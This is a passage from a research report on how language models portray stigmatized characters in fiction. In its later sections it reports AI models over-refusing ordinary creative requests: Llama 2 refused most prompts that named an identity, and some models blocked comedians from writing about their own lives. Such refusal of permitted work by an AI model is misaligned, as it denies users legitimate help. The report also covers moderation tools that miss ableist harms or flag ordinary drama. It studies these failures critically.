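In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested how well two widely used safety tools, Perspective API and OpenAI Moderation, detect this. They had six models write 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a teaching or software development job. In nearly all of them, the candidate was blind, was autistic or had cerebral palsy. Some profiles also gave the candidate's gender, nationality or Indian caste.

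The researchers worked with four experts who had disabilities to define eight kinds of harm, several of which sound kind. In infantilization, the speakers treat the candidate as less competent or independent because of a disability. In ability saviorism, they cast themselves as rescuers without any sign that the candidate wants rescuing. In superhumanization, they credit the candidate with extraordinary abilities. One model wrote, "Being blind would actually make him more cautious and detail-oriented." Superhumanization was most common for autistic candidates.

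A model that the researchers had checked against expert labels detected at least one of the eight harms in 99.7 percent of the conversations about disabled candidates, while the safety tools flagged none of them.

The 99.7 percent figure is high partly because the categories are broad. A conversation counts as harmful if one manager wonders how parents might react to a blind teacher, though real managers do wonder this and a story critical of them might well include it. The claim that a candidate can be as productive as anyone else "with the right tools" also counts, although a disabled applicant might say the same when asking for a screen reader. These are also hiring conversations rather than short stories. But the filters also missed obvious cases, like the remark about blindness, so their failure doesn't depend on the borderline ones.

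### Supervised adults

An intellectual disability limits a person's reasoning and everyday skills, such as handling money, from childhood onward. Some people with this disability live alone and have jobs, while others need care all day. In *Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities*, Coffey, Krahn and colleagues (2026) examined how five leading models write about people with intellectual disabilities. Special Olympics, which runs sports programs for them, led the work with Oregon State University.

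The models wrote about 25,000 stories, half about people with an intellectual disability and half about people with no stated diagnosis, according to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate*. The stories covered ordinary situations, including shopping, working, playing a sport and crossing a street. The comparison is informative because most adults do these things without anyone's permission.

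All five models portrayed people with intellectual disabilities as more dependent and more childlike. The characters had more supervision and less say in decisions. They were also more often young, even when the prompt gave no age. Special Olympics' *Is AI Fair?* (2026), which announced the results, points out that the organization's athletes range in age from 8 to 80.

The stories also presented people with intellectual disabilities as inspiring for doing everyday things, and showed more hesitation about including them. These findings fit together in a plot. If the other players doubt that a man can join their game, his joining it becomes a triumph. Their doubt, like "despite" in the sentence about Margaret, makes something ordinary seem like an achievement.

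Special Olympics reports one effect size: stories about people with intellectual disabilities were in some cases more than 100 times as likely to have a paternalistic tone. Like the ratios for Juan in the school stories, this figure is hard to interpret without the underlying percentages. Stories about an unremarkable adult crossing a street will almost never be paternalistic, so even a modest share of paternalistic stories about people with intellectual disabilities would produce a huge ratio.

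The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo to look for these patterns, and it was also one of the five models that wrote the stories. It might miss assumptions that it shares with the model that wrote a story. It might also find stereotypes that aren't there. A story about a character with an intellectual disability usually mentions the disability, and that mention alone could lead GPT-4-Turbo to label the character as dependent. Having people code the same stories with the diagnosis removed could show how much either problem affects the results.

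### The thirty-year-old default

Age is one of the few traits in this report that researchers have studied both with prompts that name it and with prompts that leave it open. For *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, a team in Bangladesh collected 594 stories of about 500 words each from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The team asked for stories on 22 everyday topics, such as online banking, making friends and rising prices, with versions of each prompt "for an older adult", "for a younger adult" and "for a person", and gave every prompt to each model three times.

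Claude Opus 5.5, which had written none of the stories, then recorded each protagonist's age and role in the plot. It wasn't told which model or prompt had produced each story. When a story didn't give an age, the model estimated one from clues such as retirement or the age of the protagonist's children.

When the prompt left age open, the median protagonist was 30. The median was 23 in stories for a younger adult and 72 in stories for an older one. Only 24 percent of the stories with an open prompt stated an age, but their median was also 30, so the coder's guesses don't explain the result. To compare topics, the researchers calculated

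*position = (median age, open prompt − median age, younger adult) ÷ (median age, older adult − median age, younger adult)*,

which is 0 if the default protagonist is as old as the younger adults and 1 if as old as the older ones. The average was 0.23, and every topic fell below 0.5. A position of 0.5 would correspond to an age of 47 or 48, close to the median for American adults.

Only 6 percent of the 198 protagonists in these stories were between 40 and 59, although people of that age also have debts, bank accounts and careers. Slightly more, fifteen, were 60 or older, all of them in stories by Gemini. In the stories for an older adult, Gemini named 64 of its 66 protagonists Arthur, which suggests that its portrayal of old people was narrow.

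The researchers had no human stories to compare with these, and novelists may favor thirty-year-olds as well.

### Who helps an older character

Younger characters helped the protagonist in about 55 percent of the stories for an older adult. The protagonist solved the central problem in 46 percent of those stories, compared with 57 percent of the stories for a younger adult. That difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

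| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger protagonist solves the problem | 58 | 48 | 64 |
| Protagonist of open age solves the problem | 68 | 59 | 76 |
| Older protagonist solves the problem | 58 | 47 | 33 |
| Someone older helps a younger protagonist | 25 | 48 | 19 |
| A peer helps a younger protagonist | 31 | 32 | 26 |
| Someone younger helps an older protagonist | 41 | 76 | 50 |
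| A peer helps an older protagonist | 8 | 0 | 17 |

The gap in problem solving comes entirely from Llama, the oldest of the three models. In stories by Gemini and GPT-5, older protagonists solved their problems about as often as younger ones. In all three models, protagonists solved their problems more often when the prompt didn't specify an age. When the prompt does specify one, the model seems to add a helper, such as a mentor for a young protagonist or a grandchild for an old one.

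Llama was the only model whose older protagonists received more help overall than its younger ones. With Gemini, about 49 percent of older protagonists got help from someone younger or from a peer, while 56 percent of younger protagonists got it from someone older or from a peer. With GPT-5, the figures were 76 and 80 percent. The old differ from the young in these stories mainly in who helps them. Younger characters can turn to friends their own age, while older ones tend to depend on younger people, such as grandchildren. No older protagonist in GPT-5's stories had substantial help from someone of the same age.

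The researchers saw the same pattern when they read a selection of the stories themselves. Older characters tended to be widowed, with friends who were dead or far away, and one widower's house was like a museum. Younger characters were also lonely, but their loneliness came from having just moved or being shy, problems that a plot can solve by introducing them to people.

Characters also gave help in different ways. In one story, a grandson enlarges the text on a transit app and teaches his grandmother the gestures so that she can travel alone. In another, a daughter, not her father, makes the decision to renovate his longtime home for his safety. In one of Gemini's stories, an automated refrigerator locks a drawer of food to protect its owner. Younger characters also had mentors, but usually made the decision themselves.

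Counting helpers doesn't distinguish the grandson from the daughter, because Claude recorded who solved the problem and whether the helper was older or younger, but not who made the decisions. The only evidence about decisions is therefore a set of examples, and nobody knows how common they are. Claude also rated every protagonist's warmth and competence from 1 to 7. Those ratings could have directly tested whether characters were portrayed as lovable but useless, but the paper doesn't report them.

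The wording of the prompts may explain some of the help that older characters receive. A story about online banking "for an older adult" could be about an older person or written for an older reader. A model that interpreted it the second way might reasonably have written a gentle lesson in online banking, with a grandchild as the teacher. The researchers acknowledge this ambiguity, which a prompt for a story "about an older adult who banks online" would have avoided.

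### Idealization, toxic positivity and overcompensation

Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, distinguish three ways in which praise can misrepresent people. Positive idealization shows members of a group only through flattering traits. Toxic positivity uses cheerful language to deny or play down the group's suffering, as though optimism could replace fair treatment. Overcompensation exaggerates praise to an unrealistic degree in an effort to avoid negative bias.

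The baker who is never late and repairs his employer's marriage is idealized. The story shows toxic positivity if his employer fires him after learning of his diagnosis and the story presents this as the start of an exciting new chapter. This can happen even if he is not idealized, such as when he is bad at baking. A reader can recognize both faults from the text alone, but calling the praise overcompensation is a claim about why the model wrote it, which requires evidence about how developers trained the model.

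Bombieri and colleagues asked three models to introduce themselves on social media as a person with a disability and to write about topics such as their day or their feelings. The prompts named autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression or simply "a disability". Each model wrote 360 such posts and another 360 as "a person". For comparison, the researchers collected about 1,250 posts by disabled people from six Reddit forums.

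VADER rated between 96 and 99.7 percent of each model's disability posts as positive, but 53 percent of the Reddit posts as negative. A program trained to detect signs of depression found them in nearly half of the Reddit posts and in none of GPT-4o mini's, even those it wrote as a person with depression. Words that distinguished the generated posts included "grateful", "journey" and "community". The Reddit posts used the words "pain", "job", "doctor" and "money" more often.

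The Reddit posts are a skewed baseline. People often go to a forum about depression or disability because something has gone wrong, and those having a good week may not post. The depression forum supplied 204 of the posts, but it can't account for the whole difference, because even if all 204 were negative, about 44 percent of the posts from the other forums would be negative too. The task may matter more. The models had to introduce themselves, which people usually do cheerfully, while a Reddit user may be asking strangers how to survive a denied benefit claim.

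The posts that the models wrote as "a person" were also relentlessly cheerful, with mornings that began with yoga or espresso and days that ended with homemade pasta. Most of the gap between generated posts and Reddit posts therefore has little to do with disability in particular. Comparing the two sets of generated posts is more informative. Posts by "a person" had more words about careers, food and adventure, while the disability posts had more about inclusion, strength and struggle, and more words associated with sadness. By a simple measure of tone, the disability posts were slightly gloomier, even though they idealized disabled people.

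Bombieri and colleagues also noticed that the generated disability posts tended to move from a challenge through growth to acceptance. The generated posts by "a person" mostly described a day in which nothing changed, and many of the Reddit posts ended with the writer still exhausted. Models give uplifting arcs to many characters, so such an arc is not by itself evidence of a stereotype. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), which compared short stories from eight models with human ones, found that generated characters were more likely to change during the plot. To show a stereotype, an audit of fiction would need to find that a model's disabled characters grow and accept themselves more often than its other characters.

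The study used Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are several generations behind current models, and it analyzed posts rather than fiction. Bombieri and colleagues think safety training and human feedback probably caused the idealization, since raters may prefer answers that sound respectful, but the study doesn't test this. Overcompensation is the least certain of their three criticisms, because the espresso and pasta suggest that some of the cheerfulness has nothing to do with protecting disabled people.

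### Needing help and deserving admiration

Many people with an intellectual disability need support, and so do many people in their eighties. If a developer responded to these studies by removing every helper, the stories would be inaccurate in a new way and of little use to a reader who relies on a carer. Special Olympics published a reaction to the study from Renee Manfredi, an athlete from Hawaii, who said, "Yes, I may need more support, but I am also more than that."

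Her answer suggests that whether a character makes decisions and helps others is a better standard than counting helpers. A woman in a story may need help managing money but still decide to spend it on an ugly hat, argue with her sister about it, and lend a friend her umbrella. According to the aging study, too, receiving assistance doesn't necessarily reduce a character's control.

This standard doesn't remove every conflict. Some people can't safely make certain decisions, and a daughter who overrules a father with dementia may be right. A good story could show what they both lose when she does. Whether the story about the renovated house is at fault depends on whether it shows that he has lost something.

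Inspirational portrayals are harder to judge because people with the same disability disagree about them. Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge that one person may like being portrayed as a model of resilience while another finds it disrespectful to the pain involved. Nyasha Derera, an athlete from Zimbabwe, told Special Olympics that he wants people to hear the powerful stories of inclusion.

One way to test an inspiring story is to ask whether the same act would impress anyone if a character without the stigmatized trait did it. Finishing a marathon passes this test, and going to the store fails. But the test is too strict when an ordinary act is hard for the character, as crossing a street is for a man who has spent a year relearning to walk after a stroke. A writer can show what he has achieved by describing that year. A story that follows the inspirational stereotype leaves the year out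 and relies on readers' low expectations of him.

Even critics of the stereotype can repeat it. Special Olympics advertised an article about Derera running the Berlin Marathon by saying that he "has been beating the odds for his entire life". The marathon is an achievement by any standard, but the line also treats the rest of his life as a feat, including days when he presumably did nothing unusual.

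## Softened plots and unconvincing villains

Suppose a model portrays the baker with schizophrenia as vain, often late and bad at pastry. But nobody in town minds his diagnosis, his medication has no side effects, and the voices never return. When he quarrels with the owner, they make up before the end of the page. The story includes his illness but leaves out the prejudice, relapse, anger and failure that can come with it.

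Oversanitizing a plot means removing conflict, pain or flaws to avoid offence, so the term implies a cause as well as describing the text. Safety training could produce such a story, but so could pre-training on many mild stories. Most research on softened plots also concerns fiction in general, which leaves open whether characters with stigmatized traits get the same treatment.

### One plot for 236 countries

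In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries and territories. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed for each country or territory.

Most of the stories Rettberg and Wigers read had the same plot. Someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds that people are losing touch with their traditions, and puts things right by organizing a community event. In the typical American story, a woman gives up a stressful job in the city. In one from Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their phones, so the protagonist holds a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. Fourteen of the 50 American stories had the title "The Last Train Home", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian ones had the title "The Whispering Pines". Rettberg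 and Wigers point out that in the best-known Norwegian folktales, the hero, Askeladden, instead leaves home, tricks his opponents and wins a princess and half the kingdom.

The AI-written plots also soften real conflicts. Rettberg and Wigers report that words such as "gun", "kill" and "malnutrition" are absent from the Palestinian stories. Only one story mentions a refugee camp. Soldiers force a village into it, a journalist hears about the villagers, the villagers paint murals, people around the world protest, and a peace agreement lets everyone go home. The Israeli stories never name Hamas. Their antagonists include masked individuals who try to destroy an artwork about peace, and a developer who wants to build hotels on an olive grove. But the softening is incomplete. In another Palestinian story, soldiers with batons attack a group of young men, and at the end the soldiers return and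 nothing has been resolved.

The same plot could feature the baker. The town is wary of him, he organizes a bread festival, and everyone comes to accept him.

*The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes Rettberg and Wigers's work as a "one-model, one-prompt study", and the prompt probably mattered. A request for "a Norwegian story" invites national heritage, unlike a request for a story about a nurse in Bergen. Rettberg and Wigers also closely read the stories from only four countries and sampled others, so their claim about all 236 rests partly on word counts.

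They suspect that the blandness comes partly from filtering and safety training, and partly from the model's tendency to reproduce what is common in its training text. The American stories support the second explanation. They closely resemble Hallmark Channel television films, and a newspaper analysis of 424 Hallmark films found that the heroine returns to her hometown in 40 percent of them. A model trained on summaries of those films could write "The Last Train Home" without any safety training.

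### Fewer falls and friendlier relationships

An older study, *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024), compared how often film plots and AI-written plots end badly. The researchers collected Wikipedia synopses of little-known recent films and had GPT-4 write a synopsis from each film's genre, opening situation and reworded title. People with training in literature or story analysis then sorted 440 of the synopses by arc, or how the protagonist's fortunes change.

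| Arc | Human synopses (%) | GPT-4 synopses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall | 14.6 | 1.3 |
| Fall, rise, then fall | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| Gradual rise | 4.4 | 13.0 |

In more than half of GPT-4's synopses, the protagonist got into trouble and out again. This was also the most common arc among the human writers, but GPT-4 used it more often. It also placed the major setback and the climax earlier than the human writers did, and tended to resolve them quickly.

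Many stories about addiction or dementia naturally follow a gradual fall. In *Leaving Las Vegas* (1995), an alcoholic goes to Las Vegas to drink himself to death, and he does. A model that almost never uses this arc will seldom write a story like that unless the user insists.

Relationships between characters were also friendlier. Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, compared about 1,000 science-fiction stories by two GPT and two Gemini models with 168 by people. They cut each story into about a hundred short stretches and linked any two characters who appeared in the same one. A program rated the tone of each stretch, and a link counted as positive or negative according to the average tone of the stretches the two characters shared. Each story then received a score,

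*average link = (positive links − negative links) ÷ all links*,

which runs from −1 to 1. The human stories averaged −0.061, and the models from 0.235 for GPT-4o mini to 0.659 for GPT-4o. In other words, about 47 percent of the links in a typical human story were positive, compared with 62 percent for GPT-4o mini and 83 percent for GPT-4o.

The program rated the tone of a passage, not what the characters felt about each other, so two friends who spend a story hiding from a monster would have a negative link. The human stories came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mainly out-of-copyright works, so some of the difference may be between old and new science fiction.

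### Bleak settings and tidy endings

The models in those studies date from 2023 and 2024. The closest study to a repeat with newer models is *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a model to infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words, much longer than those in most audits.

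The protagonist was morally ambivalent in 59 percent of the human stories and 38 percent of the generated ones. The generated stories more often resolved through inner understanding or acceptance (47 percent compared with 27 percent), and their narrators more often explained the theme (77 percent compared with 52 percent). *CASPER in the Machine* likewise found that generated characters were more likely to reach a definite conclusion.

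An ending in acceptance can be good, but it changes what the story is about. If a landlord evicts a tenant because he has schizophrenia and the story ends with the tenant finding inner peace, the plot has treated the tenant's attitude as the problem. Stella Young objected to the slogan "The only disability in life is a bad attitude" for the same reason.

These newer models still included some dark material. The researchers' program classed the setting as bleak and oppressive in 88 percent of Gemini's stories, the highest share of any model, but Gemini also wrote the tidiest endings. Counting grim words or gloomy settings would therefore miss this softening, because it occurs in how the trouble ends.

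Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, measured how early a reader could guess a story's ending. After each sentence, a language model wrote 100 possible endings, and a second model judged how many failed to match the real one. Once at least 80 percent of the story was known, 61 percent of the guesses were wrong for fiction from *The New Yorker*, compared with 22 percent for stories by ten leading models. The figures for two collections of amateur fiction were 31 and 38 percent, so part of the gap is between professional and amateur writers. A language model may also guess another model's endings more easily than a person would.

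Predictability weakens a plot about relapse, because readers will worry about a recovering alcoholic who walks past a bar only if they think he might go in.

### What post-training changes

Tian and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer, might have made GPT-4 more positive. But they had no version of GPT-4 without that training to compare it with.

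Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, could make this kind of comparison because the developers of OLMo, an openly published model, had released versions from several stages of its training. Li and colleagues gave each version the opening of the same human stories and had it write the rest. A program then assigned one main emotion to every sentence. These are the results for stories from *The New Yorker*:

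| Emotion | Human ending (% of sentences) | OLMo before post-training (%) | OLMo after post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20 | 47 | 7.5 |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21 | 33 | 13 |
| Neutral | 29 | 13 | 45 |

The model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors before post-training and less than half as much afterward. Sadness and warmth changed comparatively little after the first stage of post-training. If other models behave the same way, a character who loses his job because of his illness could still be sad but would be less likely to get angry.

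This is good evidence that post-training as a whole reduces conflict, at least in OLMo. It doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, match raters' preferences and solve problems with checkable answers. The effect may also be unusually large in OLMo, whose combined share of conflict and surprise fell to about 20 percent after post-training. In three other model families, the share fell to between 33 and 39 percent, only a little below the 41 percent in the human endings.

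Developers could also make fiction blander without trying to make it safer. During post-training, they often train a language model on scores that its answers get from another program, called a reward model. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of stories in which a person wrote the better one and a language model wrote the other. The reward models picked the better story much less often than when language models had written both, which suggests that they tend to score generated writing higher. A language model trained on such scores could drift further from human fiction even if nobody had penalized it for anything offensive.

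### Villains who shout

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how well models portray bad people. The researchers took 800 characters from 325 scenes in existing fiction, 200 for each of four moral levels. They gave leading models of the time a description of each character and the scene, and told them to act as an expert actor playing that character.

| Moral level | Description | Average score |
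|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | Virtuous and altruistic, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Well-intentioned, with faults or questionable methods | 3.14 |
| Egoists | Self-serving and manipulative, though not necessarily malicious | 2.71 |
| Villains | Eager to harm others, such as the boy king Joffrey in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

A language model acted as judge. It listed every point at which the performance departed from the character and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

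*S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T*,

where *D* is the sum of the severity ratings, *M* is the highest single rating, and *T* is the number of times the character speaks.

Scores dropped most between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so the models had almost as much trouble portraying ordinary selfishness as malice. The average villain scored 0.59 points below the average paragon. The formula deducts at least 0.5 points for each extra mistake of the lowest severity, so this gap is equivalent to about one minor mistake.

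In one scene from a fantasy novel, Maeve, a scheming queen, tries to seduce the paranoid king Erawan so that he will let her into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1's version made both characters angry instead of manipulative. Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool", and he threatens to send her back "in pieces". GLM-4.6, a Chinese model that had the highest villain score, kept them smiling and probing each other for weaknesses.

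Openly violent villains were often easier for the models to play. Two of the villains they played most faithfully were Francis Begbie, the brawler in *Trainspotting*, and Detta Walker, the violent second personality of a disabled woman in Stephen King's *The Dark Tower*. But the villain they played worst, the murderer John Beecham in *The Alienist*, is also violent and paranoid, so these individual examples don't establish a rule.

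Yi and colleagues blame safety training, because developers train models to avoid deceit and selfishness. Their experiment shows only a correlation, because they did not compare the finished models with earlier versions or measure how much safety training each had received. They note that the Claude models, known for strict safety training, ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 at playing villains. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 ranked lowest, and they do not describe either model's safety training as especially strict.

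The results for individual traits also don't fully fit the explanation. Among villains, the models lost more points on average for loyal characters (3.74) than for cruel ones (3.33), and no developer trains a model to avoid loyalty. Deceit may be hard to write because a liar has to say one thing, want another and keep track of what the other person knows, while a character can show anger by shouting. Testing OLMo on the same 800 characters before and after post-training would show whether the difficulty was there from the start.

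### Prejudice and hardship in stories about stigmatized characters

These studies concern fiction in general and did not compare characters who have a stigmatized trait with characters who don't. The direct evidence is mostly examples.

*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), a study of illustrated stories, gives some examples of softened plots. In one, an employer rejects a man "not only because of his facial tattoos". This implies that the tattoos were one reason among several, so a reader can't be sure that the man suffered an injustice. In another, an unfriendly Christian neighbor reconciles with a Buddhist one. The study suggests that safety training may be responsible, but these are selected cases and don't show how common the pattern is.

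Rettberg and Wigers cite a 2024 study by the literary scholar Torsa Ghosal showing that AI produces certain acceptable types of story about immigrants applying for asylum. Such stories may rarely include applicants whose lives don't fit one of those types.

Some of the audits in earlier sections seem to show the opposite. Queer characters talked about conflict more than other characters did, and the few gay and transgender characters in the workplace stories had often lost their homes. Stories about these groups evidently still include hardship, but it may not last. In the story about the girl whose parents throw her out, the social worker finds her a foster home within 100 words. The disability posts that Bombieri and colleagues studied also moved from a challenge to acceptance.

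An audit could check this by recording how stories end for characters with and without a trait, including whether the prejudice continues, whether a character with an addiction relapses, and whether anyone is still angry. Counting only whether prejudice or illness appears would give a model credit even when its story resolves the problem two sentences later.

### A thief with schizophrenia

Softening a story is most tempting when a user asks for a villain with a stigmatized trait. For example, a user might ask for a crime story in which a baker with schizophrenia steals from the till for months and lets a younger colleague take the blame.

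A model could drop the illness and write about an ordinary thief. This would spare readers another criminal with schizophrenia, which matters because nearly half of the film characters with a mental health condition in the Annenberg study were violent. But it would ignore the user's request. If models did it every time, people with schizophrenia could appear in their stories only when they behaved well, and a writer with the illness could not get help with a nasty character who shared it.

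A writer who instead drops the villainy turns him into a wronged innocent, perhaps with the flattering traits described in the previous section. A tempting compromise is to have him steal only because he had stopped taking his medication. This sounds compassionate, but it spreads the belief that schizophrenia causes crime, which a careful writer would want to avoid.

The third way is to keep both the illness and the crime but give the crime a different cause. The thief, who is proud of how well he lies, steals because the owner promised him a share of the business and then gave it to her nephew. His schizophrenia still affects his life, and his regular Thursday clinic appointment ruins his alibi. The bookkeeper who notices the missing money also has schizophrenia, and she is pedantic and rather dull.

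*The Wire*, an American television drama about crime in Baltimore, does something similar with Omar Little, a gay man who robs drug dealers at gunpoint. He robs them for money, pride and revenge, not because he is gay. One of the detectives, Kima Greggs, is a lesbian, so Omar doesn't have to represent every gay person in the city.

Giving the villain a motive separate from the stigmatized trait addresses Mitchell and Snyder's complaint that writers use disability to avoid explaining a character. The bookkeeper reduces the burden of representation only if she is ordinary, because readers could treat a saintly character as an exception, as Stuart Hall warned. She might affect readers more than the message that made no detectable difference in Wahl and Lefkowits's experiment, because she takes part in the plot, but that is a guess. A 200-word story may have no room for her, and then the motive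 matters most, since it takes only a sentence.

In this version the baker is a patient liar, a kind of character the models in the villain study wrote badly. A model that replaces manipulation with aggression would have him scream at the owner and reach for a knife, so the attempt to write a complicated thief would end in the hostile stereotype.

A model may also list a character's bad deeds instead of giving a motive. In *Automating victimhood in rage baits*, Torsa Ghosal (2026) studied stories about migrants that ChatGPT wrote in English and Bengali to make readers angry. The stories established that a character was innocent or corrupt by listing similar episodes with little to connect them. Six thefts in a row would show that the baker is dishonest but not why he steals.

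It is harder to supply a separate motive when the trait contributes to the wrongdoing. If a man steals his mother's jewelry to buy heroin, giving him another motive would be evasive, and a story in which he never relapses might be too. The writer can still decide what else the man is like and who else in the story uses heroin. In *Trainspotting*, the users include the clever, selfish Renton and the gentle, hapless Spud, both of whom steal, while Begbie, the most frightening man in the book, despises heroin.

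## Filters and refusals that keep groups out of stories

A softened story still reaches readers, but filters and refusals block some passages before anyone can judge them. Suppose the bakery also employs Ruth, a lesbian in her fifties. She tells the new man that her brother once called her a dyke at dinner, and that their mother went on passing the potatoes. The passage contains a slur, but it describes Ruth's experience of being called one.

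Software can keep passages about people with stigmatized traits out of AI-written fiction at three points. A filter may delete web pages with similar passages from the text used to train a model. When a user asks for such a scene, the model may refuse to write it. If the model writes it, a guardrail may block the result.

### Filters on training text

Developers filter web pages before pre-training because the web contains a lot of pornography and abuse. The simplest filter is a blocklist, which deletes every page containing a listed word, however the page uses it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined what one blocklist removed from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of web pages for training language models. The researchers sorted 100,000 deleted documents by topic, and only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science,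 medicine, law and politics.

The researchers also tested whether the blocklist deleted documents mentioning certain identities more often than chance would predict. They used pointwise mutual information,

*PMI = log [P(mentioned and deleted) ÷ (P(mentioned) × P(deleted))]*,

which is the logarithm of the lift used in StereoTales. It is 0 if mentioning an identity makes no difference. Words for sexual orientation had the highest values, well above words for race and ethnicity. They included "heterosexual" as well as "gay" and "lesbian", but a page about a straight couple's wedding rarely calls the couple heterosexual.

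Among the deleted documents the researchers read, 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the deleted documents they read were therefore the kind the blocklist was meant to catch, and a model trained on them might have written worse stories about lesbians. But the blocklist also deleted accounts of ordinary relationships, which a model needs in its training data to write a character like Ruth.

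In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods those reports described. The filters reduced harmful text but also made vulnerable groups more underrepresented in what remained.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four training filters and three guardrails on sentences from about 100,000 web documents. One filter, the list of sexual words used for the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, flagged 77 percent of sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 49 percent for cisgender people. It also flagged 61 percent of sentences that mentioned women, compared with 47 percent for men. The other three filters, a list of slurs and two programs trained to recognize abusive text, flagged these groups at much more similar rates. The slur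 list flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often because it contains few of the slurs aimed at them.

The percentages are high because the sample consists largely of sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves, but they don't prove that the word list is unfair. If pornography makes up a larger share of web text about transgender people than of web text about other groups, a filter that removed only pornography would produce the same gap. Either way, the model has less text about transgender people to learn from.

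### When the model refuses

In their study of generated stories, Devinney and colleagues also recorded how often a model declined to write anything. They gave Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, a set of 51 prompts about everyday situations and feelings, varying the person in each prompt and the accompanying general instructions.

When the prompt mentioned only "someone" or "a person", Llama 2 refused 3.9 percent of the time. All of these refusals came from two unkind requests, one for a description of someone who isn't talented and one for a story about a loser. When the prompt named an identity, it refused 55.4 percent of the time, ranging from 9.8 percent for "a man" to 92.2 percent for "a white Christian".

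The model refused prompts about Muslims more often than those about Christians, but it also refused prompts about cisgender people more often than those about transgender people. Among prompts that combined race and gender, it refused those about white characters more often than those about Black characters. So it was clearly not just avoiding marginalized groups. Devinney and colleagues conclude that its safety training had led it to treat identity itself as risky. "A man" was an exception, probably because the phrase hardly counts as naming an identity.

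These refusals still affect some users more than others. Llama 2 tended to make characters white and Christian by default, so a user who wants such a character can ask for a story about "someone", while a user who wants a story about a transgender Muslim has to say so and risk a refusal. Devinney and colleagues add that a refusal can insult the person asking, since it implies that nothing nice can be said about people like them.

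Models are right to refuse some requests, such as those for abuse. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, sent three models the same harmful requests about 41 groups. The models refused most often when the target was transgender people, Mexicans, Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was men, Americans, Canadians or the French, although GPT-4o's refusals did not differ significantly by gender. If models refuse as unevenly when writing fiction, a novelist could more easily get dialogue for a character who despises the French than for one who despises Mexicans, even though the second may be more useful in a novel about prejudice.

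For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues asked 20 professional comedians about their experience of refusals, in workshops held in 2023 at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe and online. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then discussed the results.

One comedian tried to write a monologue about Asian women from her own point of view, and the model replied that it was committed to "a respectful and inclusive environment". Another found that the model resisted writing a monologue about an Asian woman but readily wrote one from the perspective of a white man. A third complained that the model was "taking out the gay language" from material for a show about who decides what is acceptable. A fourth couldn't get it to work with the words "white supremacy" or "terrorist", and thought that comedians of color would run into this problem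 more often because they have more reason to discuss these subjects.

The workshops involved only a few people, all of whom already used AI in their work, and did not include controlled comparisons. Writing as a white man was easy in the workshops, but Devinney and colleagues found the opposite with Llama 2, so the direction of the bias probably depends on the model. Still, the workshops showed that a rule that protects Asian women from a stranger's jokes can also stop an Asian woman from joking about her own life, a problem that refusal rates don't reveal.

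The comedians also disagreed with the assumption that every draft has to be acceptable. One pointed out that writers moderate themselves and won't use the bad material. For example, Ruth's brother might say something much worse in a first draft, and the writer might cut it after seeing that the potatoes are enough.

### Guardrails on finished text

Guardrails usually screen a text without information about who requested it or why. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) tested one on television drama. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from synopses of 1,392 episodes from the first seasons of 100 popular series. They then ran these scripts and 81 real ones through OpenAI's moderation program, which scores a text for violence, hate, sexual content and several other categories, and flags it if any score passes a threshold.

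The program flagged 69 percent of the real scripts, compared with 19 percent of those by GPT-3.5 and 17 percent of those by GPT-4. Violence was by far the most common reason. It even flagged half of the real scripts for episodes rated TV-PG, a rating that warns only that a show may not suit younger children. Length may explain part of the gap between real and generated scripts, since the real ones averaged nearly 12,000 words and the generated ones were only a few hundred. At the time, ChatGPT hid only some flagged text and displayed the rest with a warning.

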